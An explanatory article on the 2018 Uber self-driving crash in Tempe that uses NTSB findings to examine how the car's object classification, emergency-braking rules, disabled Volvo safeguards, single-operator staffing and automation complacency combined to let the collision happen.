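# The 2018 Uber self-driving test crash in Tempe and the failure of its layered safeguards

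## Testing a self-driving car with a person as backup

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software, which was driving, detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The employee in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it.

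The fullest account of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents; it recommends changes but cannot regulate or punish. Its investigators found several safeguards besides the driving software that could have prevented the collision or made it less severe, but none did. One explanation is that Uber relied on each safeguard to make up for failures in the others. Judging that explanation requires knowing how the car worked and which safeguards were possible.

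### The car and the test programme

The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), which the ride-hailing company founded in 2015 to develop self-driving vehicles. Uber ATG took an ordinary 2017 XC90, removed the third row of seats to make room for computers, and added its own sensors and software. The NTSB calls these additions an automated driving system (ADS). An ADS does all the driving, including changing lanes, overtaking, turning and stopping at red lights. Driver-assistance products such as Tesla's Autopilot only help a driver, who stays responsible throughout. The NTSB understood Uber ATG to be aiming for a car that could manage its chosen routes without relying on a human driver. The car in Tempe was a prototype that still needed someone at the wheel.

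The ADS would engage only on routes that Uber ATG had already mapped. To make each detailed map, someone drove the route by hand while the sensors recorded lane markings, kerbs, traffic signals, slopes and buildings. In Tempe, the company also capped the speed at 45 mph, kept the cars off highways, and ruled out testing in heavy rain and snow. It did not restrict testing in the dark. The software enforced the map limit, but the person in the car was responsible for keeping to the weather limits.

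The backup person was the safety operator, whom the NTSB calls the "vehicle operator". Uber ATG's procedures required operators to monitor the road and the automated driving system (ADS), keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal, and take control in an emergency. Operators also had to report anything unusual on a tablet mounted in the centre of the dashboard. They could take control immediately by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob on the centre console.

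The Tempe site had 40 test vehicles, 254 safety operators and 16 supervisors, or about 16 operators for each supervisor. Overlapping shifts ran from 5 a.m. to 3:30 a.m. the next day, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Much of the driving took place on one 11.2-mile loop through downtown Tempe, which the fleet had completed about 50,000 times by March 2018. In *Inside a Self-Driving Uber*, a conference talk from early 2018, senior Uber ATG engineer Matt Ranney put the company's total at over 2 million miles and over 50,000 passenger trips in Pittsburgh and Phoenix. Uber ATG had stopped carrying passengers in November 2017 to concentrate on development.

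Uber ATG tested its software in simulation before putting it on the road, and Ranney worked on simulation systems for this purpose. But a simulation contains only the situations that somebody thought to include, and driving on public streets exposes the software to others. According to the NTSB, the purpose of the Tempe site was to run the cars in autonomous mode and keep improving the software. Operators flagged odd behaviour on the tablet, engineers reviewed segments of the recorded video, and new software went back into the cars.

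The people who shared those streets had not volunteered to take part in the tests. In the blog essay *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, written after an earlier incident involving a Tesla, Brad Templeton conceded that such testing puts the public at risk, since nobody expects either the cars or their human supervisors to be perfect. He thought the question was how much risk people should tolerate, and he pointed to teenage learners, who also drive on public roads with an adult beside them. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a parent next to a learner expects mistakes, and a prototype that drives well most of the time gives its supervisor much less reason to expect them.

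### From sensor to brake

The ADS relied on three main kinds of sensor. Lidar (light detection and ranging) measures distance by sending out pulses of laser light and timing their reflections. The XC90 had a single lidar on its roof, which scanned in every direction to a little over 100 metres. Radar does the same with radio waves. Eight radar units around the car alternated between a narrow scan reaching 180 metres and a wider one reaching 65 metres.

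Cameras capture an ordinary image, which let the car read traffic signs and tell a red light from a green one. The forward cameras also helped to detect and classify obstacles. The NTSB lists eleven cameras. (Its earlier *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, gives the total as ten, but the cameras it itemises also add up to eleven.)

At 45 mph a car covers about 20 metres every second, so the software has roughly five seconds to detect and respond to an object at the edge of the lidar's stated range, and about nine seconds for one at the edge of the long radar scan.

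Slides from QCon London (2018), a software conference held in the same month as the crash, divide Uber's driving software into localization, perception, prediction and planning. Localization determines where the car is. The ADS used GPS only to find the car's position when an operator switched the system on. After that, it repeatedly compared sensor data with the stored map to confirm that the car was still on its route.

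Next, the perception software combines the readings from lidar, radar and cameras, picks out separate objects, tracks each one, and calculates its speed and heading. It also gives each object a label, which in Uber's system was vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, or "other" for anything the system could not identify.

The label mattered because the software used it to predict where an object would go. The software assigned most objects a goal typical of their kind. Something labelled a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally have the goal of continuing along that lane. The software combined the goal with the object's tracking history, the stored record of its past positions, to generate several possible paths. It updated these paths as new positions came in.

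The planning software then compared those paths with the car's own. It started from the mapped route and adjusted steering and speed to avoid conflicts, usually so gently that a passenger would hardly notice. If a sudden hazard required a harsher response, a separate set of emergency rules limited how hard and how soon the car could brake.

An early mistake in this chain carries through to the later steps. Suppose the lidar detects a person walking across the next lane, but the software labels her a vehicle. It then predicts that she will continue along that lane, the planner finds no conflict, and the car keeps its speed. The car drives into her path even though the sensors worked and the planner responded correctly to the information it received. A car can therefore detect a person without recognizing that she is about to cross in front of it.

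### What stood behind the software

The NTSB describes ADS development as an iterative process that, like the development of any technology, will involve errors and failures and expose limitations. Unlike with other technologies, some of these errors happen on public roads. The agency therefore concluded that the danger posed by the software's limitations depends on the redundancies and other precautions around it. This seems to be the right way to judge a test programme, because a prototype that detects pedestrians poorly might be safer to test with strong safeguards than a much better one with weak safeguards.

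In principle, six safeguards could have stood between a software error and a pedestrian in Tempe:

- The ADS's own emergency response. Even after judging a situation wrongly for several seconds, the software could still recognise an imminent collision and brake.
- The factory systems. Volvo sold the XC90 with a forward collision warning, which alerts the driver, and with automatic emergency braking. Both could respond to pedestrians and cyclists, and they were separate from Uber's software. Uber ATG had them switched off whenever the ADS was driving.
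- The safety operator, who could brake or steer at any moment.
- A second operator in the passenger seat. Uber ATG had used one until the autumn of 2017, mainly to log events, but a second person can also spot a hazard or notice that a colleague has stopped watching the road.
- Supervision of the operators. The company banned the use of hand-held phones at the wheel, and a camera in each car filmed the operator, so supervisors could check.
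- Outside review. A regulator could have examined the test plan before the cars went out. The federal government invited developers to submit a safety self-assessment but did not require one, and Arizona asked for no application as long as someone was in the car.

These safeguards act at different times. The first three act in the last few seconds before a collision, and a second operator can too. Supervision and outside review act days or months earlier, mostly by making the other safeguards more reliable. For example, a supervisor who reviewed video from the previous week might have removed an operator who used a phone during test drives. The six safeguards are therefore not six separate chances to stop a given collision.

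Uber ATG relied on the safety operator more than on any other safeguard. The NTSB describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) proposes that developers justify giving a person that role with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A blog post presenting the paper, *Safety Argument Consideration for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), lists what the argument must establish: the supervisor is alert and able to respond in time, the supervisor handles the failure adequately, and the vehicle fails in ways that a human supervisor can realistically catch. A car that gives a clear warning ten seconds ahead might meet the third condition, but one that drives smoothly until a second before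 a collision would not, however conscientious the operator.

### False alarms and missed hazards

Developers may limit a car's ability to brake in an emergency because a system sensitive enough to catch real hazards early can also brake when there is no hazard. Smoke alarms have the same problem. A very sensitive alarm detects a smouldering fire early but also goes off every time someone burns toast. Lowering the sensitivity prevents those false alarms, but the alarm may then stay silent through the early stages of a real fire. Any setting that reduces one kind of error tends to increase the other, so reducing both requires a better detector.

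A false alarm makes a self-driving car brake hard for something harmless, such as a plastic bag or a flicker in the sensor data. Braking hard at 45 mph with traffic behind is itself dangerous. Because real emergencies are rare, even a low error rate can produce far more needless stops than necessary ones. If a car met 10,000 situations that looked a bit like an emergency and only one was real, software that wrongly braked in 1% of the harmless ones would make about 100 needless stops. Engineers could cut that to one by requiring much stronger evidence before the car brakes, but the car might then fail to brake for the real emergency too.

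Uber ATG said it held back automatic braking in emergencies because of false alarms. How often its cars had braked needlessly is harder to establish. Excluding the Tempe crash, the NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving the company's vehicles in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. These collisions are consistent with needless braking, but drivers also hit cars that brake for good reason, and the NTSB does not attribute the collisions to needless braking.

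The two kinds of error also differ in how quickly anyone notices them. Needless braking annoys everyone in the car the same day, and somebody logs it. A tendency to miss a rare hazard can go unnoticed for months because the hazard hasn't come up yet. A development team that responds to what it sees every day will feel pressure to make the car brake less readily. It can justify doing so if something else will catch the hazards the software now misses, which in Tempe meant the operator.

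### Multiplying small chances

The case for having several imperfect safeguards rests on a simple rule of probability. Suppose one safeguard fails on one dangerous occasion in ten, and a second one also fails on one in ten. If the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of the other any more likely, then the chance that both fail together is the product:

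0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

That is one occasion in a hundred. A third safeguard of the same quality would bring it down to one in a thousand, even though none of the three is impressive alone. Adding a mediocre backup can therefore take less effort than perfecting the main system to make it equally safe. Removing one such safeguard makes an uncaught failure ten times as likely, even though nothing visible changes on an ordinary day.

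The same reasoning applies to a test car and its operator. If the software makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles (again an invented figure) and the operator misses one mistake in ten, a dangerous mistake goes uncaught about once every 10,000 miles.

All of this assumes that the car and its operator fail independently. If two smoke alarms run on the same battery, which is flat one day in ten, and nothing else ever stops them, then both are dead one day in ten and the second adds nothing. Multiplying their failure rates would wrongly give one day in a hundred. Koopman and Osyk argue that a car and its operator are not independent either, because people find it harder to supervise a system safely as the system gets better.

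## How the software judged objects and emergencies before the crash

The difficulty of the safety operator's job depended on which mistakes the software made and what the car did once the software recognised danger. All of Uber ATG's XC90s ran the same system in March 2018, and the NTSB described its rules in enough detail to work through by hand. Some rules predicted where a detected object would go, and others restricted how the car could brake when a collision was close.

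### What each label implied

When the software labelled an object, it prioritised tracking by some sensors over tracking by others and favoured recent detections over older ones. Each label had its own rule for predicting the object's path.

| Label | Goal | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle or bicyclist in a traffic lane | Usually to continue along that lane | Based on the goal and the tracking history |
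| Pedestrian near a crosswalk | An explicit goal, such as crossing | Based on the goal and the tracking history |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | None | Based on measured velocity, if the label stayed the same |
| Other | None | Stays at its latest position |

The software assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" because it had not identified the object and so could not predict where it would normally head. It treated the object's current position as fixed and ignored the object unless that position was directly in the car's path. For example, if it classified two people carrying a sofa across the next lane as "other," it would treat them as a stationary object in that lane.

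The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing from their measured velocity if it kept detecting them and kept the pedestrian label. Uber ATG knew that people crossed in such places, though its software was poorly equipped to predict it. The company's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for pedestrians, including jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met real ones during tests.

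Early press coverage overstated this rule, claiming that the software could not recognise a pedestrian outside a crosswalk at all. Brad Templeton also reported this, then corrected it in *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality* (2019). One sentence in the NTSB's report is easy to misread this way, because it gives the lack of a crosswalk as a reason the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. The agency states more clearly in its analysis that the software could identify pedestrians but would not give them the goal of crossing midblock.

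Templeton concluded that the missing goal played no role in the crash because the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB, however, lists it among the reasons for the wrong prediction. Templeton's reading fits the software's rules better. But a correct label would not have ensured a correct prediction, because the software would have had only her measured velocity to base it on.

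### How a crossing object could seem not to cross

Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using that object's tracking history to predict its path. Determining whether an object is moving requires at least two positions and the time between them, but after each label change, the prediction software had only one position.

Suppose someone drags a large wheeled bin across a road at 1.5 metres per second. The bin starts 6 metres from the lane of a self-driving car, which is 100 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. The bin will enter the lane after four seconds. The car will arrive after five, when the bin is 1.5 metres into the lane. The car's software takes one reading a second and keeps switching its classification of the bin between "vehicle" and "other".

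| Time | Bin's distance from the car's lane | Car's distance from the bin's line of travel | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6.0 m | 100 m | Other | Standing still |
| 1 s | 4.5 m | 80 m | Vehicle | Along its own lane |
| 2 s | 3.0 m | 60 m | Other | Standing still |
| 3 s | 1.5 m | 40 m | Vehicle | Along its own lane |
| 4 s | 0 m | 20 m | Other | Standing still, at the edge of the car's lane |

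The software locates the bin correctly every time but never predicts that it will cross. If it had kept the first two positions, it could have calculated after one second that the bin was moving sideways at 1.5 metres per second and would be in the car's lane three seconds later. The car would then have had 80 metres to stop, which requires gentle braking of 2.5 metres per second squared (m/s²). Without that history, the software detects the conflict only when the bin reaches the lane. Stopping in the remaining 20 metres requires braking at 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage on an ordinary road.

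The real software worked much faster than this. The crash log has entries a tenth of a second apart, and a label sometimes lasted for several readings. The extra readings are of limited help, because the bin moves only 45 centimetres in three tenths of a second and the label "vehicle" still comes with the goal of driving along the lane. According to the log, when the software kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for Herzberg long enough to have some history, it predicted that she would travel along the lane she was in.

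Under the rule the NTSB described, the software immediately assigned a newly labelled bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. The log shows that the software sometimes predicted instead that a newly labelled object would stay where it was, and gave it a path along the lane only at a later reading. With either prediction, the software would fail to anticipate an object crossing the road.

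Templeton regards discarding the tracking history as the real technical error, more serious than the wrong labels. He argues that self-driving systems misclassify things all the time, and that tracking should make up for it because a car can follow an object's movement without knowing what the object is. A reader commenting on another post on his blog, *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, was less sure that tracking and classification can be separated so easily. To follow an object, the software must match the cluster of points it detects now to the one it detected a moment ago, which can be difficult without good classification, especially for a bicycle that is side-on to the car.

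A later system supports Templeton's point that labels are unreliable. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a tracker that uses fixed roadside lidar. It classified 47 of 48 objects correctly, judged by the label each object had for most of its track. The exception was a cyclist who rode straight towards the sensor and so looked as narrow as a pedestrian. One of the 47 also went through several labels while the system was still estimating its size. The study suggests giving the software more memory, so that it favours the label that is most probable across the object's whole track. Uber's software instead discarded an object's earlier history whenever its label changed.

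A later self-driving system also classified a pedestrian inconsistently. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reconstructs the October 2023 crash in which a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The taxi's software began tracking her 38.3 seconds before the impact and dropped the track 2 seconds before it, then classified and tracked her only intermittently.

Uber ATG's later software kept an object's history when its label changed, so keeping it was at least feasible. The NTSB does not report why the 2018 version discarded that history.

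It is harder to say how much each part of the software was to blame. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024), which uses the Tempe crash as its example, points out that a wrong predicted path could come from a fault in the prediction software or from a wrong label it received. The paper proposes asking what would have happened if one part had worked correctly.

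As far as the published rules show, the software might have predicted a crossing from measured velocity if it had consistently labeled her a pedestrian. If the labels had still changed but the software had kept her full history, it would at least have had evidence of sideways movement. Either fix might have been enough, so it makes little sense to call either fault the only cause of the wrong prediction.

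### When braking became an emergency

Once a predicted path crossed the car's own, the ADS had to work out how hard to brake. It treated the situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking of more than 7 m/s² or a jerk of more than 5 m/s³. Braking at 7 m/s², which the NTSB also writes as 0.71 g, takes about 16 mph off a car's speed every second. Jerk is how quickly the braking increases. At 5 m/s³, a car needs 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 m/s².

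Neither limit reflected what the car could physically do. Tempe police calculated that the XC90 could slow at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that stretch of road. The software's deceleration limit left more than a fifth of that braking capacity unused.

The threshold translates into a distance. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking steadily at a rate *a* stops in *v*²/2*a*. At 19.3 metres per second (43 mph), roughly the test car's speed when the software recognised the emergency in Tempe, that gives:

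19.3² ÷ (2 × 7) = 26.6 metres

A stationary obstacle would count as an emergency if stopping before it required braking at more than 7 m/s². The jerk limit, which restricts how quickly braking can increase, moves this threshold considerably farther from the obstacle. While the braking builds up over 1.4 seconds, the car covers nearly 25 metres and slows by only about 5 metres per second. It then needs almost 15 metres more to stop, for a total of about 39.5 metres.

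The threshold also created an abrupt change in behaviour. Leaving jerk aside, an obstacle 27.0 metres ahead requires braking of 6.9 m/s², which was within the limits, so the car could start braking at once. About 0.04 seconds later, at 26.2 metres, the same obstacle requires 7.1 m/s², and the car would do no emergency braking for a full second.

### One second without emergency braking

During a one-second period called action suppression, the automated driving system withheld the braking it had planned while it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path. The operator could also use that time to take over.

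The car did not alert the operator when suppression began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* says the system alerted the driver and handed back control at that moment, but the NTSB's final report contradicts this. Operators had to notice the hazard themselves and judge whether to act, since Uber ATG expected them to step in only if a collision was truly imminent and not when the software had made a mistake. An operator who was already watching the hazard could do both. Any other operator had no signal from the car that the one-second period in which Uber ATG relied on them had started.

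Uber ATG introduced suppression because of false alarms. Soon after the crash, Fortune (2018) reported a similar reason for switching off Volvo's factory braking, that the company wanted to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final report connects the false alarms with Uber's own software and gives other reasons for switching off Volvo's braking.

Uber had a serious argument for suppression, since its software was immature and needless hard stops in traffic are dangerous. *Don't watch TV while safety driving*, also on Templeton's blog, says the software called for hard braking "out of the blue too often to be trusted with that decision". The safety driver could tell a drifting plastic bag from a child at a glance. The ADS could still brake at up to 7 m/s² whenever it detected a problem early enough, so suppression affected only the harshest manoeuvres.

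Statistics also offer a reason to distrust sudden emergencies. A lidar that reaches more than 100 metres should normally detect a real obstacle well in advance, so if something first appears 25 metres ahead, a sensor error is a likely explanation. The reader who commented on *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* defended a short delay on these grounds, and compared it to a driver moving a foot to the brake and then realising that the object in the road is only a bag.

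Adding a backup system can make false alarms worse. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several ways of combining driving software with a second channel that checks it. In two tests, the second channel detected an object that was not there, and two designs that always responded with a fixed intervention braked hard. A design with no second channel was unaffected because it never received the false detection.

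Checking a signal over time reduces false alarms. *LSRE* (2025), a study of software that recognises dangerous traffic situations, tested its system on 30 minutes of uneventful simulated driving. The classifier alone wrongly reported danger in 8.29% of video frames. A filter that took earlier frames into account cut that to 0.98%. Because the drives contained no real hazards, the test did not measure how much the filter would delay the system's response to one.

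The NTSB wrote that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", because errors are to be expected in a system under development. But it objected to the combination of that delay with what the software did next.

A commenter on Templeton's blog objected that Uber's rule delayed the response to every emergency, including real ones, whereas a filter might learn to recognise exhaust fumes or a blowing bag and ignore them. The reader answered that the delay gives the software time to distinguish real emergencies from false alarms, but agreed that a second was far too long and suggested 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. *Don't watch TV while safety driving* adds that the car should have braked moderately during the delay and sounded an alert. The reader opposed the alert, arguing that in a well-designed system nearly all of these alarms would be false and the noise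 would only annoy people.

A needless chime does far less harm than a needless emergency stop, although operators do learn to ignore an alarm that keeps going off for no reason. The worry about violent manoeuvres justifies caution with the brakes, but it doesn't explain why the operator heard no alarm.

The statistical argument has another weakness. Sudden obstacles are usually false only if the rest of the software notices real ones early, and Uber's prediction rules made that less likely. The wheeled bin was in view for four seconds, but the software kept discarding the evidence that it was moving, so it still registered as a sudden hazard. The path-prediction rules could therefore turn an ordinary crossing into the kind of late detection that the emergency rules treated as probably false.

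### Why full braking was out of reach

If the situation was still hazardous after the one-second delay, the software calculated whether braking at up to 7 m/s², within the jerk limit, would avoid the collision. If so, the car would brake up to that limit. If not, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually, but would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

The software's rules still allowed the car to brake hard after suppression, but only under conditions that were almost impossible to meet. This follows from the rules the NTSB describes, though the agency does not make the argument itself.

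Suppression began only if the car could not avoid a collision within its limits. If the car could have avoided the collision by waiting one second and then braking, suppression would not have begun. So if a real obstacle stayed where the software expected it to be, the car still could not avoid the collision when the second ended, and the software would not use the full-braking option.

The stationary obstacle from the earlier calculation shows how quickly the braking needed to avoid a collision increases. The obstacle starts 26.6 metres away, where stopping in time requires braking at the 7 m/s² threshold, and the car continues at 19.3 metres per second. The table ignores the jerk limit.

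| Delay before braking | Distance left | Braking needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 m | 7.0 m/s² |
| 0.1 s | 24.7 m | 7.5 m/s² |
| 0.3 s | 20.8 m | 8.9 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 17.0 m | 11.0 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 7.3 m | about 25 m/s² |

After a one-second delay, stopping in time would take nearly three times the braking that the police thought possible on that road. Even a tenth of a second's delay would require braking harder than the software's limit of 7 m/s². The length of the delay still matters, though. If the car immediately braked as hard as its grip allowed, it could just about stop after a delay of 0.3 seconds, the longest the reader on Templeton's blog would have accepted, but not after half a second.

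The rule still fails when the jerk limit is included. The emergency then begins at about 39.5 metres, and a second later about 20 metres remain. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of 9.2 m/s² even if the brakes respond instantly, which is more than the software allowed and slightly more than the police figure for the road.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a mathematical study of failures in automated driving, shows that interrupted braking can cause a crash even when the car starts with plenty of room. In its example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second has 112.5 metres in which to stop, which requires braking at only 1 m/s². After two interruptions of about two seconds each, the car hits the vehicle ahead at 6 metres per second, even though it is braking at 8 m/s² by the end.

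The full-braking option could help if the danger shrank during the one-second delay or had never been as great as the software thought. When the danger was real and unchanged, the car did not brake hard. A car ahead might brake sharply and then ease off, so that a collision the software had thought unavoidable came back within its limits. A pedestrian might speed up or step back. The software might also correct its estimate of an object's position or direction, which could happen often because Uber's labels were so unsteady. If the hazard turned out to be false, the car did not need to brake at all.

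This undercuts Uber's reason for the rule. False alarms are the greatest concern when an obstacle first appears, because the software has little evidence that it is real. A hazard that is still there after a second of checking is more likely to be real, so the case for braking is stronger. Yet at that point the software only issued an alert and slowed the car gradually. The check could prevent a needless stop, but confirming the danger did not make the car brake harder.

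The software's rule against braking for a collision that was already unavoidable made this worse. Ordinary automatic emergency braking aims to reduce the severity of crashes as well as prevent them, because hitting someone at a lower speed does less harm. The NTSB found that the rule increased the risk of testing on public roads. Uber ATG later removed both the suppression and the rule, and reported no increase in needless hard braking. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph and had changed much else in the software, so the result does not show that the 2018 version could have done without suppression at 45 mph.

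## How the backups outside the software were reduced, 2016 to March 2018

Uber ATG's emergency rules left the hardest cases to safeguards outside the software. Two of those safeguards, Volvo's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, came with the car.

### Volvo's warning and braking

When a trained operator drove the test car by hand, both systems worked as they would in any other XC90. They switched off when the operator engaged the ADS, which was still a prototype, and came back on when the operator took over again. According to the NTSB, Volvo had given Uber ATG access to its systems so that this would happen automatically. Pedestrians therefore did not have the protection of Volvo's automatic braking while the ADS was driving. Airbags and seat-belt pretensioners stayed on throughout, but those protect only the people inside the car.

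Both companies told the NTSB that the two sets of equipment were incompatible. The two sets' radars used the same frequencies, and a radar that picks up another radar's signal instead of its own echo may register an object at the wrong distance or one that isn't there. Volvo had also not designed the XC90's brake module to rank competing commands, such as a gentle slowdown requested by the ADS and an emergency stop requested by Volvo's system.

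These were real engineering problems, and interference between the two radars could have made the car less safe. But the problems could be solved, and by December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber ATG had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system would have priority when. The collision warning only alerts the driver, so the brake conflict was no reason to switch it off, although the radar interference could have affected it.

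Uber ATG's automated driving system (ADS) did not fully replace the Volvo system that the company had switched off. Unlike Volvo's system, it would not brake hard solely to reduce the severity of an impact. The NTSB concluded that the ADS was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than Volvo's system.

Federal law allowed the XC90 to operate with its forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets minimum safety standards for new vehicles, but none of them required either system, so the XC90 still met every applicable standard. NHTSA also had no safety standard for automated driving systems.

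### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat, watched the road, and prepared to take over. The other, called an event tagger, sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path, and noted unusual events and unexpected behaviour by the ADS. In September and October 2017, Uber ATG gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat.

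Uber ATG told the NTSB that a new tablet on the dashboard had made tagging simple enough for one person to do while monitoring. It called the switch to one operator per vehicle an operational decision that let it increase the number of test vehicles. The 254 operators at the Tempe site could staff 254 shifts alone, compared with 127 in pairs.

Uber described the tagger as a note-taker and said the tablet had taken over most of the note-taking. This argument has some merit, because a person typing on a laptop is not an ideal lookout, and the NTSB agreed that the tablet made the work less complex. But the agency thought the second person had also been a safeguard who could spot hazards and whose presence reminded the driver to stay attentive. That reminder works even when the tagger is looking at a laptop, since few people would take out a phone at the wheel with a colleague beside them. Removing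 the second person also gave the remaining operator a new reason to look away from the road occasionally.

Fortune, relaying a New York Times report, wrote that Uber went down to one person per car despite safety concerns. General Motors' self-driving affiliate Cruise used two people per car, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn't Designed to See Jaywalkers* (2019).

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement appended to the final report that Uber ATG dropped the second person because the tagging had become easier and "everything was going so well", and he called this complacency. Uber did not give the NTSB that second reason, and leaked company documents suggest that the cars were not doing especially well.

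### How often the cars needed help

The documents came to light days after the crash. *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018) drew on about 100 pages of them and on two people familiar with the Phoenix-area operation. The cars had trouble in construction zones and next to tall vehicles such as big rigs. As of March 2018, Uber was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per "intervention" in Arizona. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, said its cars in California had averaged nearly 5,600 miles the year before between times the driver had to take control to get out of trouble.

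Some outlets reported the target as if Uber had met it. Boing Boing (2018), for example, wrote that Uber's cars needed human intervention every 13 miles on average. If the company was struggling to reach 13 miles, the real average was presumably lower.

The comparison with Waymo is less clear than it looks, since the two companies drove on different roads and probably counted different things. IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*, which describes an earlier leak, shows that Uber measured the distance between interventions of any kind and between "critical" interventions, in which the driver took over to avoid possible harm or damage. A third measure covered "bad experiences" such as harsh braking. If the 13-mile target counted every intervention, it included many that happened when there was no danger. Still, different definitions alone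 can't easily explain the gap. Even if Waymo would have ignored nine out of ten of Uber's interventions, its cars would have gone about 43 times as far between interventions as Uber's.

The cars had probably improved. At the time of the earlier leak, they were driving over 20,000 miles a week and needed a human to intervene in every mile. If the measure stayed the same, even approaching 13 miles between interventions was a considerable advance.

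A target for miles between interventions might also encourage operators to wait before intervening, because the figure improves if the car corrects itself. There is no published evidence that Uber's operators did this. The NTSB cites a similar criticism by Koopman and Osyk of California's rule that developers report how often their systems disengage. A developer can improve its figures by keeping the system engaged for longer, closer to the limit of what it can handle safely.

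Uber also expected its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, to visit the Arizona team in April 2018, according to 12 News, a Phoenix television station. He had considered shutting down the self-driving programme before deciding that it mattered to the company's long-term prospects, according to New York Times passages quoted by Boing Boing. The team saw his visit as a critical opportunity to show progress and wanted to take him on a ride without human intervention.

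The reports do not establish that this pressure caused the missing safeguards. Uber ATG had gone down to one operator about six months before the planned visit, and it switched off Volvo's braking for technical reasons. The visit is better evidence that in March 2018 the team had to demonstrate a car that could complete a ride without anyone touching the wheel.

### What the remaining operator had to do

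The sole operator still had to monitor the car with hands and foot hovering over the controls, and now also did the tagging. Before the car left the garage, the operator inspected the sensors, the disengagement button, the cameras and the tablet.

On the road, the operator used the tablet to tag three kinds of event: something of interest outside, such as a stopped school bus; odd behaviour by the ADS; and an equipment fault in the car. Each tag took one or two taps while the car was moving, and operators were supposed to make it as soon as they safely could. When an operator took control, two icons appeared on the tablet for ten seconds, one for hazardous situations and one for harmless ones. The operator was supposed to press the right one if possible, then pull over or finish the route before reporting to a supervisor.

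None of this is much work, but at 45 mph the car travels 40 metres during a two-second look at the screen. The icons also appeared just after something had gone wrong, when the operator had most reason to watch the road.

Uber ATG allowed operators to drive for up to ten hours in a shift. It required a break of 20 to 40 minutes after at most four and a half hours of driving and recommended a break every two and a half hours. On the night of the crash, a lap of the downtown loop took about 24 minutes, so an operator could drive 11 laps before having to stop.

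Uber ATG required applicants for the operator job to be at least 21, with one to three years of driving experience and no major traffic violations in the previous three years. They did not need a commercial licence, because the cars weighed too little to count as commercial vehicles. Uber ATG then trained its operators for at least three weeks. In the first week, trainees studied company policies and learned to drive the car manually. In the second, they practised handling emergencies on a closed course and on the road, learned the limitations of the ADS, and then took written and driving tests. In the third, a mentor supervised them on the routes they would drive.

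Uber ATG said the hovering posture was meant to keep operators vigilant and let them take over quickly. The posture alone seems unlikely to do much for vigilance, since a person can keep a foot over the brake while looking at something else.

The operator in the Tempe crash joined in June 2017 and began training as an event tagger. On 25 October 2017, she switched to training as a sole operator. The NTSB found that neither her experience nor her knowledge of the system was a factor in the crash. She knew that the car made mistakes. Transport Topics reported that she told investigators it would sometimes swerve towards a bicycle.

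### Why people watch automation badly

Researchers call the underlying problem automation complacency. The NTSB draws on Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, which describes it as paying too little attention to an automated system and its output, typically because the system seldom fails. Earlier research on vigilance, or how well people watch for rare events, had found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are uncommon.

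A made-up example shows how an operator might learn to look away. Suppose a test car makes a mistake that needs an immediate takeover once in every 1,000 hours. If the operator looks down for five seconds, the chance that a mistake begins in that time is about one in 720,000. Almost every time she looks up, nothing has happened. She comes to believe that looking down is safe, and she could keep doing it for years before a mistake began while she was looking down.

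One of the experiments the NTSB cites found that complacency developed within half an hour. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people work through 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some, the routine caught a steady share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine were much worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one. When monitoring was the only task, participants noticed failures very well whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

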